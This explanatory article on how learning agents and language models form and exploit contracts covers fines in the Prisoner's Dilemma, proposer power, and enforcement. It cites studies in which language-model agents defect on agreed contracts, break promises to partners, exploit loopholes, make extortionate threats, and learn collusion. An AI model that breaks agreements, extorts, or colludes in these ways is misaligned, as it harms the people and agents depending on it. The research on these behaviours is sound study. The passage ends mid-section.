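# How learning agents exploit contracts and commitments

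## How learning agents make binding agreements

A contract between AI agents is an agreed rule that moves reward between them, or binds their actions, depending on what happens after they agree. Researchers study contracts because agents that each pursue their own reward often reach an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached. A binding agreement can fix this, provided that something other than the agents' goodwill enforces it. But a contract can also harm one of its signatories or an outsider. An agent may use one to take nearly all of the gains, to back a threat, or to profit from a partner that learns badly. Whether it can do so depends largely on who can propose a contract, who can refuse it, and who enforces it.

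### Agents, games and equilibria

A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error. At each step it observes some part of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many repetitions it adjusts its policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase its total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, so the agent maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ is just below 1. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) set γ at 0.99 in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*.

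When several agents share an environment, they play a Markov game, in which the current state and all the agents' actions together determine each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. Each agent's best policy depends on the others' policies, which are also changing.

Game theory can describe where such a process might settle. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. In games that unfold over time, this definition allows some equilibria that rest on plans no player would carry out if the moment came. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules those out because its strategies must form a Nash equilibrium from every point that play could reach, including points it never does reach. The usual way to find one is to reason backwards from the last decision.

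Some games are simpler to analyze. If one action gives a player a higher payoff than another no matter what the other players do, the first strictly dominates the second, and a rational player never chooses the second.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma, with and without a fine

The standard example has two players, A and B, who choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The table lists A's reward first.

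| A | B | Rewards without a contract | Rewards with a fine of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| cooperates | defects | −3, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| defects | cooperates | 0, −3 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| defects | defects | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

Without a contract, defection is the dominant strategy. A player who defects gets 0 instead of −1 if the other cooperates, and −2 instead of −3 if the other defects. So both players defect and get −2 each, although each would get −1 if both cooperated.

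This makes the game a social dilemma, a situation in which each player's own incentives lead the group to a worse result. Hughes and colleagues use a precise definition for two players. Mutual cooperation must beat both mutual defection (here −1 against −2) and cooperating with a defector (−1 against −3). Players must also have a motive to defect, which can be greed (0 beats −1), fear (−2 beats −3) or, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both.

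The players already know everything about the game, so more information would not help them. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) therefore classes the game as a commitment problem, in which neither player can make a credible promise. If one player could bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, the other would do best to cooperate too.

Learning does not solve the problem either. Hughes and colleagues note that independent reinforcement learners find the defecting equilibrium of such games in practice, though no theorem guarantees it. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on four one-shot dilemmas and found that the recent ones also defected consistently, in most cases every time. The older GPT-4o was the exception, cooperating about half the time, though less in a public goods game. The researchers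 had told each model to maximise its own points, so the results apply to agents with selfish instructions and do not measure how the models treat people in general.

Suppose both players have signed a contract under which a defector pays 1.5 to the other player, the fine that *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) uses to illustrate its method. A lone defector's reward falls from 0 to −1.5, and its partner's rises from −3 to −1.5. If both defect, the fines cancel. Cooperation is now the dominant action, because it yields −1 rather than −1.5 against a cooperator and −1.5 rather than −2 against a defector.

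Any fine above 1 would work, because defecting gains a player exactly 1 whatever the other player does. Two rational players never pay it. The fine leaves the total in each row of the table unchanged, at −2, −3, −3 and −4. The contract changes what each player does only by changing who bears the loss when somebody defects.

### Proposing and vetoing a contract

The example assumes that the players have already signed. Christoffersen and colleagues supplied the missing part, a procedure by which selfish agents arrive at a contract in any Markov game, and their paper is the origin of the line of work that runs from 2022 to 2024. It had forerunners. Hughes and colleagues mention an earlier algorithm, Coco-Q, that let two learning agents sign binding contracts and make side payments, which are promised transfers of reward that depend on the outcome. The 2022 paper made contracting a general addition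 to a game, in four steps:

1. One agent, the proposer, picks a contract from the contract space, the set of contracts that the rules allow. The contract states, for each state of the game and each combination of actions, how much reward every agent gains or loses. These amounts must sum to zero. The contract may also include a payment on signing.
2. Each of the other agents, the acceptors, accepts or refuses. Every agent has a veto.
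3. If all accept, they play the original game, and the environment adds the agreed transfers to their rewards as play goes on.
4. If anyone refuses, they play the original game with the original rewards.

Under the contract θ, agent i's reward for the joint action a in state s changes from rᵢ(s, a) to rᵢ(s, a) + θᵢ(s, a), where the θᵢ add up to zero across the agents.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, we can predict whether the acceptor will sign by reasoning backward from how the players would act afterward. If they have signed a contract that imposes the fine, both cooperate and get −1 each; otherwise both defect and get −2 each. Each player's fallback value, the reward it expects without a contract, is therefore −2. The acceptor signs because doing so gains it one point. The surplus is the total reward under the contract minus the sum of the fallback values, which is −2 − (−4) = 2.

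The example also shows why the theory relies on subgame perfection. If the acceptor's strategy is to refuse every offer, and the proposer therefore offers nothing, neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. They are in a Nash equilibrium, and both go on defecting. But if the proposer did offer the fine, the acceptor would lose a point by refusing. A rational acceptor would then abandon its plan to refuse, so subgame perfection excludes that plan.

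The main theorem of Christoffersen and colleagues generalises this reasoning for ideal rational players. It assumes that all agents fully observe the game, that a single agent makes the proposal, and that the contract space is rich enough, roughly meaning that transfers can depend on any conduct that matters. Under those assumptions, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts produces socially optimal behaviour, which maximises welfare (the sum of all affected agents' rewards). The theorem does not determine who receives the surplus or guarantee that a learning algorithm will find any of these equilibria.

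The journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), relaxes the first assumption and shows that a richer contract space leads to higher welfare even when agents see only part of the state. The paper also adds a training method meant to help learners explore the many possible contracts, and tests it in simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource. A typical test environment is Cleanup, a small simulated world where apples grow only while an agent cleans a river. Cleaning earns no reward, but a contract can transfer some of the other agents' rewards to the cleaner.

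The contract spaces in such experiments are much narrower than the theorem's. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) observe in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* that the agents in this earlier work bargain only over the parameter of a fixed contract, such as the size of a payment whose conditions the researchers wrote in advance. The experiments therefore test whether agents can agree on a good value for that parameter, and are weaker evidence that agents could write good terms themselves.

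Small changes to the procedure can also affect whether agents cooperate. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues gave to language models, every agent designs a contract, all of them vote, and the winning contract goes forward. The researchers prove that good outcomes are still possible in equilibrium, but so is a bad one in which every agent rejects the contract and defects, because an agent loses nothing by refusing if its partner is refusing anyway. They also cite an older result by Jackson and Wilkie that side payments do not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma when players commit to them unilaterally, without the acceptor's consent.

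The models' average reward across the four dilemmas rose from 0.07 without any mechanism to 0.80 with contracts, on a scale where 0 is universal defection and 1 is universal cooperation. Average rewards were lower with repeated play, reputation or a mediator than with contracts. Each combination of models ran only three times, so the average is more reliable than the result for any single pairing.

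### What the enforcer controls

All of this assumes an enforcer, which is whatever carries out the terms. Existing systems fall into four kinds according to what the enforcer controls. These kinds differ in how much breach, or violation of the terms, they leave possible.

| Machinery | What happens after signing | Enforcer | Can a signatory breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfers of reward | Rewards change according to the terms | Training environment | No |
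| Binding actions | The agreed actions replace free choice | Training environment | No |
| Contracts run as programs | Code acts when its conditions hold | A program | Only where code cannot compel performance |
| Natural-language contracts | Someone must interpret the words | A judge model, or nobody | Possibly, and freely if there is no judge |

The contracts of Christoffersen and colleagues belong in the first row because their design makes breach impossible. A player that signs the fine and then defects fulfills the terms by paying 1.5. The terms may still measure the wrong thing, but that is a separate problem. Contracts also differ from gifts in this respect, because agents that can only give each other reward when they like have no way to promise it.

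Such certainty requires an enforcer that can observe the agents' relevant conduct and alter their rewards. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues (2025) argue that changing agents' incentives directly may not be feasible in practice, and propose binding actions instead. In Dafoe and colleagues' terms, binding actions are a "hard" commitment device because they remove options, whereas a fine is a "soft" one because it changes what an action is worth. Zhu and colleagues divide each time step into three stages. Each agent first proposes an action, then sees the other proposals and decides whether to commit. In the third stage, the environment executes the proposed actions if every agent has committed; otherwise, each agent chooses freely.

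In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players can each propose cooperation and commit to it. A player that proposes defection gains nothing, since its partner can decline. Zhu and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation becomes a Nash equilibrium, and the best one for both players. This result is weaker than the 2022 theorem, which covers every subgame-perfect equilibrium. Hughes and colleagues had already given reinforcement learners a contract channel in 2020, where agreements became binding only if the agents proposed the same joint plan. They also tried a version that replaced automatic enforcement with punishment.

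An agreement that only fixes the players' actions can fail where one that also includes payments would work. Tewolde and colleagues give a game in which one player can either earn 1 by itself or earn 0 by taking an action that lets the other earn 10. The first player has no reason to sign an agreement that only fixes actions, but if the other player also agrees to pay it 5, both end up with 5.

Agents can also make binding agreements outside the training environment, using contracts that run as programs. A smart contract, for instance, is code on a blockchain that transfers money when its conditions hold, and the other party can inspect it beforehand. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) expect such software to be more useful in the short term than legal threats, to which language models may not respond reliably. But these contracts need trustworthy digital information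 about whether their conditions hold, such as a report on a building's condition. Users can also get around some kinds of commitment. For example, if an agent is committed to an action by a change to its internal weights, its user can still shut it down.

Wyse and colleagues directly compared agreements written as programs with agreements left in plain language. In their game, two language model agents cross a board of coloured tiles, using up a chip of the matching colour for each step, and each agent lacks the chips of one colour. Before moving, they can negotiate which tiles they will cover for each other. In the programmatic version, a judge model turns the negotiation into structured data, both agents approve it, and the game then transfers the chips automatically. An agent can still fail to fulfil the agreement by running out of chips, in which case its score drops to zero. In the natural-language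 version, the judge rereads the whole negotiation at every turn, without turning it into structured data, and decides whether the agreement covers the proposed move.

On boards where each agent needed the other, both reached the goal in 79% of games with the program, 61% with no contract and 46% with the natural-language contract. Wyse and colleagues report that the judge ruled accurately, and the two kinds of contract covered about the same number of tiles. Contracts of both kinds seldom covered every tile the agents needed. The results differed because agents with natural-language contracts proposed fewer than half as many further deals, often giving the contract as the reason. The six models all date from 2025 and each played only against a copy of itself, so the size of the gap may not hold for newer models or mixed groups.

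When an agreement has no judge, keeping it is up to the agents who signed it. The same game includes non-binding promises to pay for a partner's later moves. Without a contract, agents failed to keep 32% of these promises on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model. Some of these failures happened because an agent's inventory was empty, not because it chose to break the promise.

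Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, studied the problem in a setting closer to commerce. A customer and a supplier negotiate a catering contract in ordinary language, then carry it out over several simulated weeks with uncertain prices, spoilage and delivery losses. The researchers translate each contract into a formal constraint on the course of events. Because a supplier can miss a delivery through bad luck, they count a strategy as compliant if it satisfies the constraint with high probability. Even by this standard, language model agents defected against cooperative counterparties in 16% to 90% of episodes, and did so just as consistently when the contracts were easy to satisfy. Directly telling the agents not to defect, or describing institutional incentives in the prompt, reduced the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, but the agents then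 earned significantly less.

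## What counts as exploiting an agreement

Breach is easy to define because a contract's terms state what each signatory must do. But an agent can also exploit an agreement without anyone breaking its terms. To identify such cases, we have to compare what each agent gets with what it would have got in some other situation, called the baseline.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone. A chess player who uses a weakness in an opponent's defence takes advantage of the opponent, but not unfairly. Exploitation does not always leave the victim worse off than before. In a standard example, a seller charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. The water saves her life, so she is better off than if she had not bought it, but worse off than if she had paid a fair price.

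### Five kinds of misuse and their baselines

In this constructed example, agent A can clean a river that flows past agent B. Cleaning lowers A's reward by 1 and raises B's by 7. An outsider, C, lives downstream. Without a contract, A does not clean, and the rewards of A, B and C are 2, 2 and 4.

| Case | What happens | Rewards of A, B, C | Who loses, and against what baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
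| Fair exchange | B pays A 4 to clean | 5, 5, 4 | Nobody |
| One-sided contract | A proposes a price of 6.9 and B accepts | 7.9, 2.1, 4 | B, against an equal split of the surplus (5) |
| Extortion | A threatens pollution that would leave B with 0, and B pays 1.5 to prevent it | 3.5, 0.5, 4 | B, against its reward had A made no threat (2) |
| Profit from an error | B thinks cleaning is worth 9 and pays 8 | 9, 1, 4 | B, against what a competent agent would have accepted (at least 2) |
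| Harm to an outsider | B pays 4, and A flushes the waste downstream | 5, 5, 1 | C, against its position without the contract (4) |
| Loophole | B pays 4 for the removal of some waste; A dumps that much in and takes it out again | 6, −2, 4 | B, against its reward had the contract served its purpose (5) |

**A one-sided contract** leaves one signatory with almost none of the surplus. B still gains 0.1 by signing, so a comparison with its fallback value shows no loss. Distance from an equal split measures how lopsided the terms are, but an equal split is a poor definition of fairness. If the hiker values her life at $1 million, nearly all of the surplus from the sale goes to her, and an equal-split standard would imply that she is exploiting the seller. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer proposed using the price in a hypothetical competitive market where nobody has special information or is under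 undue pressure. This standard is hard to apply to two agents in a simulated world with no market.

**Extortion** is gaining by threatening to make another agent worse off than it would otherwise have been. The fallback value is misleading here because once B believes the threat, it expects 0 without a contract, so paying 1.5 looks like a gain of 0.5. The right baseline is what B would have had if A had made no threat, not what B received last time. The lecture handout *Coercion* (2026) gives the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises prices. The customers are worse off than before, but the merchant has only made them a poorer offer.

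**Profiting from another agent's error** means gaining from terms that a competent agent with the same information would have refused. A competent B would never pay more than 7 for cleaning. It would pay 6.9 if the only alternative were no contract, so a one-sided contract does not always involve an error. But if the rules allowed counteroffers, a competent B might hold out for a better price, and accepting 6.9 could then be an error.

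**Harm to an outsider** is not included in the surplus, which covers only the signatories. In the example, the signatories gain 6 and C loses 3, so welfare rises from 8 to 11. If C lost more than 6, welfare would fall. Dafoe and colleagues point out that better cooperation can harm those it excludes, as when bidders in an auction agree on prices.

**A loophole** is conduct that satisfies the terms but defeats their evident purpose. A has removed the agreed amount of waste, so it has not breached the contract. B's loss is the difference between what it got and what it would have got from a clean river. B also falls below its fallback value here, although a milder loophole might only reduce its gain.

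One contract can fit several of these definitions. For example, an agent might threaten its partner into a contract that also harms an outsider.

### Commitments behind promises and threats

If polluting the river would leave A worse off, B has reason to doubt that A would do it if B refused, so the threat works only if A can bind itself to carry it out. For this reason, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey of dangers from interactions between AI systems. They define committing to a course of action as making it impossible or harmful to oneself to back out, and they call a commitment credible if others believe the agent will follow through.

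The ability to make binding commitments can make an agent trustworthy, for example if it can bind itself to erase private information after using it. But the same ability also helps extortionists. Ransomware is more effective when the attacker can credibly promise to restore the victim's data after payment.

Hammond and colleagues describe several further risks. An agent may use a commitment to shift risks or costs to others. An agent that commits to cooperate whatever happens may lose out to partners that adapt to its inflexibility. If an agent commits to retaliate automatically, a false alarm can trigger retaliation that no human can stop. Commitments can also protect against threats, because extortionists have less reason to threaten an agent that has bound itself never to pay. Few agents could make such commitments when the survey appeared, and Hammond and colleagues recommended early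 experiments to demonstrate both the risks and the benefits.

Dafoe and colleagues ask whether commitments that need several parties' agreement, such as legal contracts, might favour cooperation more than unilateral ones do. This is plausible because a contract needs the other party's consent, while a threat does not.

### The argument from consent

If consent protects agents in this way, it is natural to conclude that a contract all parties accept cannot exploit any of them. Each could have refused, after all. The argument needs three premises:

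1. Each agent judged correctly what the contract was worth to it.
2. Nobody had manipulated the fallback values.
3. When the first two conditions hold, acceptance is enough to make a contract fair.

Even if all three are true, the conclusion covers only the signatories, because outsiders have accepted nothing.

Learning agents can easily fail the first condition because they have to estimate from experience what a contract is worth. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), the conference version of their 2022 paper, suggests that unreliable estimates early in training may explain why standard training with contracts did poorly in complex environments. Experience also corrects mistakes, because an agent that loses by signing learns to refuse. This is a reasonable defence of the argument for an agent that keeps learning and often meets similar contracts, but not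 for one whose policy is fixed or one facing unfamiliar terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that unequal knowledge is not always unfair, giving the example of universities, which charge for information.

A party's fallback value can be low for reasons that make the resulting bargain suspect. Suppose a seller will take no less than $100 for her phone and a buyer will pay no more than $200. The Nash bargaining solution selects the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their fallback values. If each dollar matters equally to both, the price is $150. But the seller would accept $100 only because a burglar has emptied her hotel room and she needs money at once. With more time, she might have sold the phone for $1,000.

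Sometimes one party causes the other's weak position. Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* describes the philosopher David Zimmerman's view that offering a badly paid job is coercive if the employer also prevents the worker from finding a job elsewhere. An agent can also manipulate its own fallback value. Christoffersen and colleagues found that when two or more agents can propose contracts, one may use its contract to steer play towards states in which it would do well by refusing another's offer. It can then demand more for accepting, and the equilibrium may no longer maximise welfare.

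The best reply is that almost anything agents do affects somebody's fallback value, and most of it is harmless. Someone who forgot her lunch will pay more for a sandwich, but the seller has not wronged her. A builder who charges the normal price to replace a house that an arsonist burned down profits from an injustice without exploiting the owner. The second premise should therefore exclude only cases where the party that gains changed a fallback value by doing something it would not have done without the effect on the bargain. The phone buyer did not do this, so if $150 is unfair, it is unfair for some other reason.

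The desert sale casts doubt on the third premise. The hiker knows what water is worth to her, and the seller did not strand her there, yet many people still find the price unfair. Defenders of such sales appeal to the non-worseness claim, which holds that if the seller has a right not to deal with her at all, a deal that both accept, and that benefits both and harms nobody else, cannot be worse than no deal. Banning such sales might leave her without water.

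Most theorists of exploitation doubt this claim, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One practical answer is that the parties might make a different deal if this one were forbidden. A monopolist barred from charging an exorbitant price might still sell at a reasonable one. An agent that makes take-it-or-leave-it offers is in a similar position, so limiting its demands could leave the acceptor with more. But the limit could also prevent a contract that both agents would have preferred to no contract.

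The argument therefore succeeds only in part. If the first two premises hold, no signatory should expect to do worse by signing than by refusing. But the division may still be unfair even if every signatory accepts it.

### Three hard cases

**A proposer takes the whole surplus but leaves nobody worse off.** This happens in the proof of Christoffersen and colleagues' main theorem, where the acceptors are indifferent between signing and refusing. The researchers call the result "clearly unfair" in some settings, but of no concern in others, such as a fleet of robots coordinating their locations. By the definitions above, the contract is one-sided but involves neither extortion nor error. Philosophers would disagree about whether it is exploitative. Hillel Steiner, for instance, would call it exploitative only if an earlier injustice had improved the proposer's terms. How the surplus is divided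 among AI agents matters if they act for different people, but not if they all have one owner.

**An ambulance must compensate slower cars for letting it pass.** In a test environment built by Christoffersen and colleagues, an ambulance approaches a merge behind several cars that can drive at only a quarter of its speed. The ambulance loses 100 units of reward for every time step before it gets through. Each car loses 1, so the cars have no selfish reason to give way. The ambulance can propose a contract that gives each car reward in proportion to how far behind the ambulance it is when the ambulance crosses, and takes reward from any car still ahead.

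Suppose three cars give way, using invented numbers. The ambulance saves 10 time steps, worth 1,000, and each car loses 5, so the surplus is 985. If the ambulance makes the offer, it only has to pay each car slightly more than 5, which is a one-sided contract at the cars' expense. If the cars could make a joint offer, they could demand almost 1,000 in total. If the four vehicles split the surplus equally, the ambulance would pay about 754 in total, though few people would say it owes the cars that much.

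The philosopher Robert Nozick's work on coercion helps explain the disagreement. According to Kiener, Nozick distinguished two baselines for deciding whether a proposal is a threat: what would normally happen and what morality requires. The cars would normally stay in front of the ambulance, so by the first baseline they are offering it a service. If drivers have a duty to let ambulances pass, the cars are threatening to withhold what they owe by the second baseline. The simulation's rewards include no such duty. By the definition used here, the cars commit extortion only if they obstruct the ambulance more than they would if nobody could pay them.

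**An agent accepts payment to refrain from harm it was already going to do.** Nozick's example is a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day proposes not to if the slave performs some task. The proposal improves on what normally happens, but morality requires the owner not to beat the slave at all. Nozick concluded that the proposal is a threat, because the relevant baseline is the course of events the slave would prefer.

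A test based on what the recipient prefers, or on whether the activity bothers the recipient, may cover too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* discuss an account under which Smith coerces Jones by offering, for a fee, to change television habits that Jones dislikes. The definition of extortion used here is narrower. Suppose polluting the river earns A 3 and costs B 5. If B pays A 4 to stop, each gains 1, and this is not extortion because A would have polluted anyway. If polluting earned A nothing and A did it only where B could pay, the same payment would be extortion. This definition also excludes the slave owner, but the beatings are wrong whether or not he bargains over them.

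To judge whether a trained agent would pollute without being paid not to, the proper comparison is with an agent that trained where no such payment was possible. An agent that trained with contracts available may have learned to pollute whenever its partners refuse to pay, because they then give in. If we hold its policy fixed, it would pollute even without the payment, but it learned to do so because polluting led to payment.

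### Why the definitions do not require intent

All five definitions compare rewards or conduct in different situations, so we can apply them without knowing whether an agent meant to exploit anyone. Some philosophical accounts include a mental condition. Benjamin Ferguson's requires that the exploiter gain unfairly and either believe that the gain wrongs the other party or be at fault for not believing it. One of his reasons is that calling someone an exploiter normally implies blame. Researchers who want to know how a contract rule affects agents' rewards do not need to decide whether a policy is to blame.

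Hammond and colleagues similarly note that it may be hard to ascribe intent to a simple trading algorithm. Such algorithms can still learn to collude because it is profitable, even if their developers never wanted them to. We can likewise treat a threat as a pattern of conduct in which the agent does harm after a refusal, stops after payment, and would not do the harm if payment were impossible. Identifying a loophole does require someone to identify the purpose of the people or agents that wrote and accepted the terms, but the policy that defeats this purpose need not represent it.

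## How the proposer of a contract can keep all the gains

An agent that can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer can in theory keep the entire surplus. Christoffersen and colleagues' proof that contracts maximise welfare relies on this behaviour, so the theory predicts both the highest possible total welfare and a very unequal division of it. There is much less evidence about how trained agents divide the gains than about how large the gains are.

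### The proposer's share in theory

The proof in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* reduces to a short calculation using W, the highest welfare the agents could produce together, and dⱼ, the fallback value of acceptor j.

1. An acceptor whose vote decides the matter signs if the contract gives it more than dⱼ, and refuses if the contract gives it less. The proposer therefore has to leave each acceptor with at least dⱼ.
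2. Transfers add up to zero, so the agents' rewards under any contract add up to the welfare that their conduct produces, which is at most W. Once every acceptor has its minimum, at most W − Σdⱼ remains for the proposer.
3. The proposer can get this maximum. It offers a contract with fines so large that every agent follows the welfare-maximising plan, and adds a payment on signing that takes from each acceptor whatever the plan would give it above dⱼ. If the plan would leave an acceptor below dⱼ, the payment goes the other way.
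4. An acceptor that gets exactly dⱼ loses nothing by refusing. But if it did refuse, the proposer would have to offer slightly more, and however little it added, it could have added less. It would then have no best offer, so in equilibrium the acceptor signs.

The proposer's reward is W − Σdⱼ, where the sum runs over the acceptors. Subtracting the proposer's own fallback value gives its gain, which equals the whole surplus. The formula also implies that an agent can raise its share by lowering the others' fallback values, without producing anything useful.

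In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a fine of 1.5, W is −2 and the acceptor's fallback value is −2, so the proposer should be able to get −2 − (−2) = 0. A signing fee achieves this:

| Fee the acceptor pays on signing | Does it sign? | Proposer's reward | Acceptor's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | Yes | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | Yes, though it gains nothing | 0 | −2 |
| 1.2 | No, and both defect | −2 | −2 |

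The acceptor owes the fee whether it then cooperates or defects, so the fee does not weaken its reason to cooperate. After paying a fee of 1, it gets −2 by cooperating with a cooperative proposer and −2.5 by defecting. When both cooperate, the proposer gets 0, which is what it would have got in the original game by defecting against a cooperator. The acceptor's −2 is what each player would have got in that game if both had defected.

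Welfare is −2 in each of the first three rows, so the fee affects only how it is divided. The proposer keeps everything above the others' fallback values, which gives it a reason to choose the plan with the highest total. It would have the same reason if a rule gave it half of the surplus, so efficiency does not require such an unequal division. The inequality comes from the proposer's right to make the only offer and its freedom to set the fee.

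Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that designers who want fair outcomes limit the transfers a contract can make. Such limits could reduce welfare by ruling out payments that the best plan needs. Designers could also change the proposer's objective. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) reports that a proposer whose objective includes fairness can learn contracts that make outcomes more equal without a loss of efficiency.

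### Why the first experiments could show little of this

In the theory, the proposer can set incentives with one part of the contract and divide the gains with another. In the experiments of Christoffersen and colleagues, the proposer chose a single number and could not add a signing fee, which made a one-sided contract impossible in two of the five test games.

One was a Prisoner's Dilemma for up to eight players, in which a defector pays a fine that the others share. Once the fine is large enough to deter defection, nobody pays it, so every player gets the same reward no matter how high the proposer sets the fine. The other was a public goods game. Each player decides how much of one unit to invest in a common pool, which returns 1.2 times the total in equal shares, and the contract charges players for whatever they hold back. When everyone invests the full unit, each player gains 0.2 and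 nobody pays the charge.

The remaining games allowed somewhat more inequality. In Harvest, where apples regrow faster near other apples, the contract fines an agent for picking apples where few are left, and agents that comply pay nothing. But in Cleanup the other agents pay the cleaner up to 0.2 for each piece of waste it removes, and in the traffic game the ambulance pays the cars that give way. These payments continue even when everyone behaves as the contract intends. A proposer that benefits from a clean river would want the lowest payment at which another agent still cleans it. In the theory, the proposer could reduce the cleaner's gain further by charging a fee, but it could not do so in this game.

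Christoffersen and colleagues plotted only welfare, averaged over five training runs, so we cannot tell from their results whether proposers kept most of the gains. Their training method also differed from the theorem, which gives each acceptor a veto. Agents first learned to play under randomly chosen contracts, then learned which contracts to propose and accept. To help the proposer explore in this second phase, the researchers counted the votes of only two randomly chosen acceptors. In a game with eight agents, five of the seven acceptors therefore had no say in any given decision, and a contract could pass during training even if it left one of them below its fallback value.

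Haupt and colleagues' later result, that richer contract spaces lead to higher welfare, also concerns only total welfare. For example, adding a signing fee to the Prisoner's Dilemma makes the contract space richer. Total welfare stays at −2, because the fine alone already produces cooperation, but the acceptor's reward can fall from −1 to −2.

### Language models bargaining over help

More direct evidence comes from CT-Bench, the game of coloured tiles in which Wyse and colleagues compared programs with natural-language contracts. They recorded each player's score and designed half the boards to put one player in a much stronger position.

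The board has 16 tiles, with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Those two tiles are green, and half of the others are red and half blue. The two players, Red and Blue, each begin with 14 chips of their own color and 2 green ones. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and one that doesn't scores nothing.

The experiment used 80 boards. On 20, each player can reach the goal alone, and on another 20 neither can. On the remaining 40, the asymmetric boards, Red can finish alone but Blue needs at least one red chip. Each of six models played every board against a copy of itself, with instructions to be selfish and to cooperate only if it would strictly benefit. Red always opens the negotiation, but Blue can make counteroffers, and the two have up to eight turns to agree.

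The models also negotiated contracts over points, in addition to the two kinds over tiles. Each player promises the other between 0 and 20 points, which are transferred if the promiser reaches the goal. On an asymmetric board, Blue can use such a promise to give Red a reason to help.

In one published negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, Blue needed a single red chip. Red asked for 20 points. Blue offered 5, and Red came down to 18. Blue then proposed 15 but said in the same message that it would accept 18. Red insisted on 18 and got it.

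One-way terms like these, where only one player stood to receive points from the other, appeared on 39% of boards. For the two Qwen models, they appeared in 74% of cases on asymmetric boards. Red did best when it made a take-it-or-leave-it offer. On asymmetric boards, such offers went with an average net gain of 7.4 points (the points Blue promised Red minus those Red promised Blue). This is a correlation, since another model labeled the tactics after the fact. Red may have made such offers mostly when Blue's need was obvious.

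However, a contract with one-way payments is not necessarily one-sided. Only one player needs help on these boards, so we would expect only one to pay. To see who gains, we have to compare each player's score with what it could get alone. Suppose Red has a six-move route that needs only its own chips, and Blue's best six-move route includes one red tile. Alone, Red keeps 10 of its 16 chips and scores 70, while Blue scores 0. If Red spends a chip on Blue's red tile, Red scores 65 and Blue scores 75 before any payment between them. The total rises from 70 to 140, so the surplus is 70. The table shows some ways to divide it.

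| Agreement | Red's score | Blue's score | Red's gain | Blue's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 0 | – | – |
| Each pays for one of the other's tiles | 70 | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Blue pays 18 points | 83 | 57 | 13 | 57 |
| Blue pays 20 points, the most allowed | 85 | 55 | 15 | 55 |
| Blue pays 40 points | 105 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Blue pays 75 points | 140 | 0 | 70 | 0 |

Under these assumptions, the 18-point contract gives Red less than a fifth of the surplus. The aggressive bargaining succeeded only within the narrow range the rules allowed. With no limit on transfers, an ideal proposer would demand 75 points, and even an equal split would require Blue to transfer 40, twice the maximum allowed. The average net gain of 7.4 points is only slightly more than the 5 points Red loses by giving up one chip.

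CT-Bench shows that language models will use a strong position to demand better terms, but its point contracts could not show a proposer taking most or all of the surplus.

### Agreed terms and actual rewards

The players also often failed to produce the gains they had agreed to divide. A point contract gives Red a reason to help Blue but does not move any chips, so the players still have to arrange the help through non-binding promises. They signed point contracts in 92% of games, but their joint score averaged 78% of the maximum, compared with 77% without a contract. GPT-4.1 signed one in every game, but there was no asymmetric board on which both of its copies scored more than they could have alone. In another version of the game, where players swap chips immediately instead of promising to cover later moves, both did so on 7% of these boards.

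Tile contracts written as programs move the chips automatically, and with them the joint score rose to 89% of the maximum. With natural-language tile contracts it was 75%, although the players signed these slightly more often. On boards where each player needed the other, agents that turned down a further deal cited the natural-language contract 94% of the time, compared with 74% when the contract was a program. Natural-language contracts lowered the joint score even more in the version with immediate swaps, where it was 64% of the maximum on the same boards, compared with 93% with no contract.

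The high inequality that Wyse and colleagues report on asymmetric boards, including those with point contracts, probably has more to do with Blue's failure to finish than with the number of points exchanged for help. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which in a two-player game runs from 0, when the scores are equal, to 0.5, when one player has everything. The coefficient is 0.5 if Red reaches the goal and Blue never does, but only about 0.09 if the players carry out the 18-point contract in the table.

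### Fairness or missed opportunities

Tile contracts benefited the weaker player most. On asymmetric boards, Blue's average score was 68% higher with the programmatic version than without a contract, while Red's did not change significantly. In 49% of cases on these boards, each player agreed to pay for the same number of the other's tiles.

This could mean that the models were being fair. Claude Haiku 4.5 appealed to fairness in 74% of negotiations, compared with 39% for the other models. The two Llama models argued in 17.5% of negotiations that their partner needed them more, compared with 54% for the rest.

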